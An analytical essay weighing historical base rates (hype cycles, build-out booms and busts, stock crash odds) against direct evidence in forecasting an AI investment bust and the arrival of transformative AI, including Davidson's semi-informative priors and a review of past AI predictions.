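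In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly hype cycle lists and found that more than 200 technologies had appeared on the main list since 2000, over 50 of them only once. The Economist article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended this work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the "trough of disillusionment" never come back.

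Together, these two estimates imply that about half of the technologies fell into the trough, since a fifth of the total is 40% of one half. The other half includes some that vanished and some, such as cloud computing and social media, that succeeded without a bust. The share that reached wide use could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

Gartner's lists are also a questionable sample. Its analysts choose the entries, and a technology can drop off because it failed, was renamed or became too ordinary to mention.

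The article suggested "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. In the latest Census Bureau figure it cited, 5.1% of American firms used AI, slightly down from earlier that year. By mid-2026 the share was about 21%, though part of the increase came from a broader survey question. A base rate is most useful before anyone knows the outcome. Chatbots and coding assistants are already widely used, so the count is more relevant to household robots and other products that hardly anyone owns yet.

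### How often build-out booms end in a bust

Wide use of a technology does not protect its investors, as the railways showed. Warren and Gildea report the largest count of booms that required a physical build-out. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 such booms. Three in four ended in a bust, including those in British bicycles in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

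Their article does not explain how Gildea found the booms or defined a bust, and these choices can change the result a great deal. Historians write more about booms that ended badly. If the count missed another 100 build-out booms that ended without a bust, the 150 busts would be half of the total instead of three quarters.

Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, tried to avoid this bias by studying 58 technologies, some with bubbles and some without. Their account of the telephone shows how hard it can be to classify a case. In 1879 National Bell struggled to sell shares with a face value of $100 for even $50. Months later, after it settled its dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, the last of those shares sold for $600. Telephone shares later rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to about $150 by the summer of 1884 and then recovered to between $200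 and $230. A rule that counts every fall of 40% as a bust would include the telephone. Goldfarb and Kirsch reserve "bubble" for cases in which naive investors or foolish arguments drove up the price, and they leave open whether the telephone was one.

The result also depends on what counts as one boom. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, sorted 914 AI companies into themes such as computer vision and self-driving cars. Funding for a theme fell by more than half in 14 of 84 year-to-year comparisons. But private investment in AI as a whole has not fallen by more than 22% in any year since 2013, so the many busts in a count of themes would not appear in a count that treats AI as a single boom.

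*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, a study by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and two colleagues, reached a similar figure using a different method. The researchers looked for bubbles in the share prices of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), reports bubbles in about 73% of cases. The researchers defined a bubble by price alone, as a rapid rise followed by a fall.

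The sample contains only innovations that proved important, so it cannot show how often technologies fail after a boom. But nearly three quarters of these innovations went through a bust, so a bust is poor evidence that a technology has failed. According to INFORMS, the innovating companies' shares even beat the market between the start and the end of the bubble.

Self-driving cars are a recent example. In Huxiu's data, their funding fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then rose to $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, all in 2025 dollars. The recovery did little to help most of the original investors, because Waymo received 68% of the money raised from 2024 to 2026.

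### How often shares crash after a steep rise

Greenwood and colleagues chose their cases by a fixed rule, which makes their count easier to trust. In the table, a crash means a fall of at least 40% within the next two years.

| Rise over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 20% |
| **100%** | 53% |
| **150%** | 80% |

Results outside the United States were similar. In 31 other countries, 53 of 107 rises of at least 100% led to a crash.

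However, the 21 American crashes are not all independent evidence, because eight of them belong to two stock-market booms, those of the late 1920s and the late 1990s. The odds also help little with timing. In the cases that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after passing the 100% mark, and someone who sold at that point would have missed a further 30% rise.

The Nasdaq had fallen about 12% by November 5, 2026, which was far from a crash by this definition. Huxiu reports that Nvidia lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks, but Greenwood and colleagues measured whole industries, not single companies.

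The warning signs of a crash that Greenwood and colleagues identified include heavy share issuance and a faster rise in newer firms' shares than in older firms'. AI companies have raised a lot of money. By Huxiu's figures, AI received 82.7% of American venture investment in 2026, up from 35.3% in 2021, and the typical gap between a company's funding rounds shrank from 15 months to 7. These deals are mostly private, so the finding about public shares may not apply exactly, but they are a reason for more concern about a crash.

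### Adjusting the odds for AI's revenue

Evidence about a particular boom can move the estimate away from the base rate. Warren and Gildea see two similarities between AI and past busts. Investors can buy shares in AI-only companies, and outside money, much of it borrowed, pays for the construction. But earlier builders added capacity before they had enough paying customers, whereas AI infrastructure revenue currently exceeds the yearly cost of the data centers in service.

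An example with hypothetical numbers shows how much that difference might matter. Suppose that 150 of 200 booms went bust, and that revenue ran ahead of cost in a fifth of the busts and half of the 50 survivors. AI would then belong to a group of 55 booms with strong revenue, made up of 30 busts and 25 survivors. Strong revenue would lower the chance of a bust from 75% to about 55%, so a bust would still be slightly more likely than not.

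Other features could raise the chance of a bust again. If 60% of busts but only 40% of survivors relied heavily on borrowing, and borrowing was unrelated to revenue within each group, heavy borrowing would bring the chance back to about 64%.

Revenue may also be a weak guide to which booms end in a crash. Among the American price rises that Greenwood and colleagues studied, sales growth did not help predict which would crash, though it helped somewhat in other countries. If strong revenue were equally common in busts and survivors, the chance of a bust would stay at 75%. AI could also lose its advantage if revenue grew too slowly to cover the data centers that companies have already committed to.

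### How often anything transforms the economy

Transformative AI would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. If the only earlier cases are farming and the industrial revolution, there have been two such changes in about 12,000 years, or one every 6,000 years. The National Science Board's list of general-purpose technologies has five examples from roughly the last three centuries, or one every 60 years. A forecaster who starts from the Board's list instead will think a transformation is 100 times as likely in any given year.

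This is the reference-class problem. One event belongs to many classes, and there is no way to choose among them by counting. The first class here contains changes of the right size but has only two members. The second has more, but most of them changed the economy much less than the industrial revolution did.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to make these choices explicit. He estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. AGI could exist before it transformed the economy, so his estimates are only an indirect guide to transformative AI. He asked what would be reasonable to believe for someone isolated since 1956 who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI.

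Davidson began with a rule from the French mathematician Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's answer amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. For AGI, the same rule gives a 1 in (n + 2) chance of success in the next year after n years of unsuccessful attempts.

This rule is absurdly optimistic at the start. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that it would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a number that the forecaster has to choose:

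chance of success next year = 1 / (N + years tried)

Here 1/N is the chance of success a forecaster would have given the first year of research. At the outset, the forecaster would also have expected about an even chance of success within N years. Davidson considered how often ambitious scientific projects succeed and how often new technologies transform work, and favored values of N from 100 to 1,000.

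Researchers had been trying for 70 years by the end of 2026. The last column of the table combines the chances for each of the next ten years, which fall slightly from one year to the next.

| N | Chance in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 (Laplace's rule)** | 50% | 1.4% | 12% |
| **100** | 1% | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| **300** | 0.33% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
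| **1,000** | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years without AGI are strong evidence against Laplace's rule. Under that rule, where N is 2, the chance of going that long without AGI would have been 1 in 71, compared with 81% if N were 300. Someone who found the two values equally plausible in 1956 should now favor 300 by about 57 to 1.

But the same 70 years barely change the estimate of someone who started with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, which falls only to 1 in 370. Davidson concluded that past failure is not strong evidence that AGI is far away. A very low estimate has to come mainly from a prior belief that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

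### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1956 involved far fewer people and much less computing power than a year does now. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems, as one attempt. A year in which computing power grows by 50% then contains about 41 attempts, and a year in which it quadruples contains about 139.

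These are his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A calendar year** | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| **1% more researcher-years** | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| **1% more computing power** | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

After combining the methods and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He considered anything from 1% to 18% by 2036 plausible. He chose the weights by intuition, so the figures are rough.

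In a LessWrong discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and called the method useless. Another replied that the method's results depend mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes behind it. The reply is accurate, but it means that the results depend mostly on which classes the forecaster chooses.

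Epoch AI noted another weakness in the method, which ignores how capable current AI is. In 2022 this made its near-term estimates too high, because AI was still far from AGI. Now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, ignoring current capabilities probably makes the estimates too low.

### How accurate forecasters have been

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts. Simon's 1965 prediction fits this pattern. If people in different decades all predict human-level AI in "about twenty years," most of them must be wrong, so the latest such prediction deserves little weight on its own.

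Huxiu collected 239 public AI promises with target years, going back to 1958, and reports outcomes for 124 of them. Of those, 13 came true on time, 5 late and 17 in part, while 89 have not come true. The on-time rate is about 10%, or 28% counting late and partial successes. The late ones took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as promised. The article also argues that optimistic dates help companies raise money before their technology works.

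The 239 promises are a poor sample of AI forecasts in general, because Elon Musk made 78 of them and 95 concern self-driving cars. The 10% figure is therefore a better guide to promises about robotaxis than to forecasts of what a language model will be able to do.

More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AGI "could come as early as 2026," according to *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (Barfield, 2025). This claim is hard to score because it gives no latest date. Amodei described what he calls powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. The mathematical results of 2026 meet part of that description, but METR found that the best models could not yet design useful AI evaluations.

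Some other well-known claims are easier to check:

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mar. 2024** | Elon Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Not met |
| **Jan. 2025** | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Partly met, mainly in programming |
| **Mar. 2025** | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Late; one company reached about 90% of code changes in 2026 |
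| **June 2025** | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI that finds new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Met in mathematics |
| **Oct. 2025** | Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI will have an AI research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own account |

These predictions were more accurate than those of the executives who promised self-driving cars, though five famous claims are not a representative sample. The claims about what models could do were more accurate than those about how quickly workplaces would change. All five also concerned the same or the next calendar year, which is easier to predict than the following decade.

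Academics were more doubtful. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that the disagreement may partly reflect career choices, since people optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies pursuing them. If so, agreement among a company's staff is weaker evidence than it seems.

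Independent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on standard tests. The forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

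AI researchers' forecasts changed quickly too. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. A change of 13 years in one year suggests that the researchers either had little confidence in the exact date or had good reason to revise it.

Executives' predictions of dates that were too early are compatible with forecasters' predictions of dates that were too late. The forecasters' worst misses were about test scores, which developers can raise without regulatory approval or changes to a factory. Many of the executives' failed promises were about products that had to work safely on public roads. Transformative AI would require both better models and widespread changes in how people work, so neither record is enough to predict when it will arrive.

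### How much weight base rates deserve

Satell (2026), in *The AI “New Era” Illusion*, argues for relying on the past. He recalls the weak productivity growth of the early computer age and thinks AI will have a similarly limited effect, because people spend most of their money on houses, food, cars and other things that AI hardly changes. He argues that technologies change the world, but rarely all at once, and he expects this boom to end in a bust.

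The argument for using base rates rests on more than a general distrust of novelty. Investors in earlier booms also had good evidence about their technology, and some were right about it but still lost money. Much of the evidence for rapid AI progress comes from companies that sell AI or from tests with answers that a computer can check. A forecaster who starts from base rates is less likely to disregard how similar hopes turned out whenever a new result appears.

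The best reply is that a base rate should matter less as direct evidence accumulates. A doctor might start with how common a disease is, but a reliable enough test can outweigh even a very low base rate. Davidson meant his estimates as a starting point for people who would then consider other evidence.

With N at 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 2.6%. If the progress seen by 2026 was ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by the end of 2036 as if it won't, that chance would rise to about 21%. If the progress was 100 times as likely, the chance would rise to 73%. Starting from the 12% that Laplace's rule gives, progress that was ten times as likely would raise the chance to 58%.

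The disagreement is largely about that multiplier. Rapidly growing time horizons, new mathematical results and METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research support a high one. Small measured effects on national output and weak performance on tasks that require judgment support a lower one, since AI could keep improving at mathematics and programming and still be unable to do most other work.

Base rates therefore deserve more weight in predicting a bust than in dating transformative AI. Many past investment booms ended in ways we can count, and even strong revenue changes the odds only moderately in the worked example. But only one or two past transformations were comparable in size to transformative AI, and Davidson's estimates range from 1% to 28% depending on choices that historical data cannot settle. Forecasting its date therefore requires more reliance on direct evidence, which does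 not necessarily support an early date. The most informative new evidence would be sustained success on long, open-ended work outside programming and mathematics, because current results leave the most doubt there.
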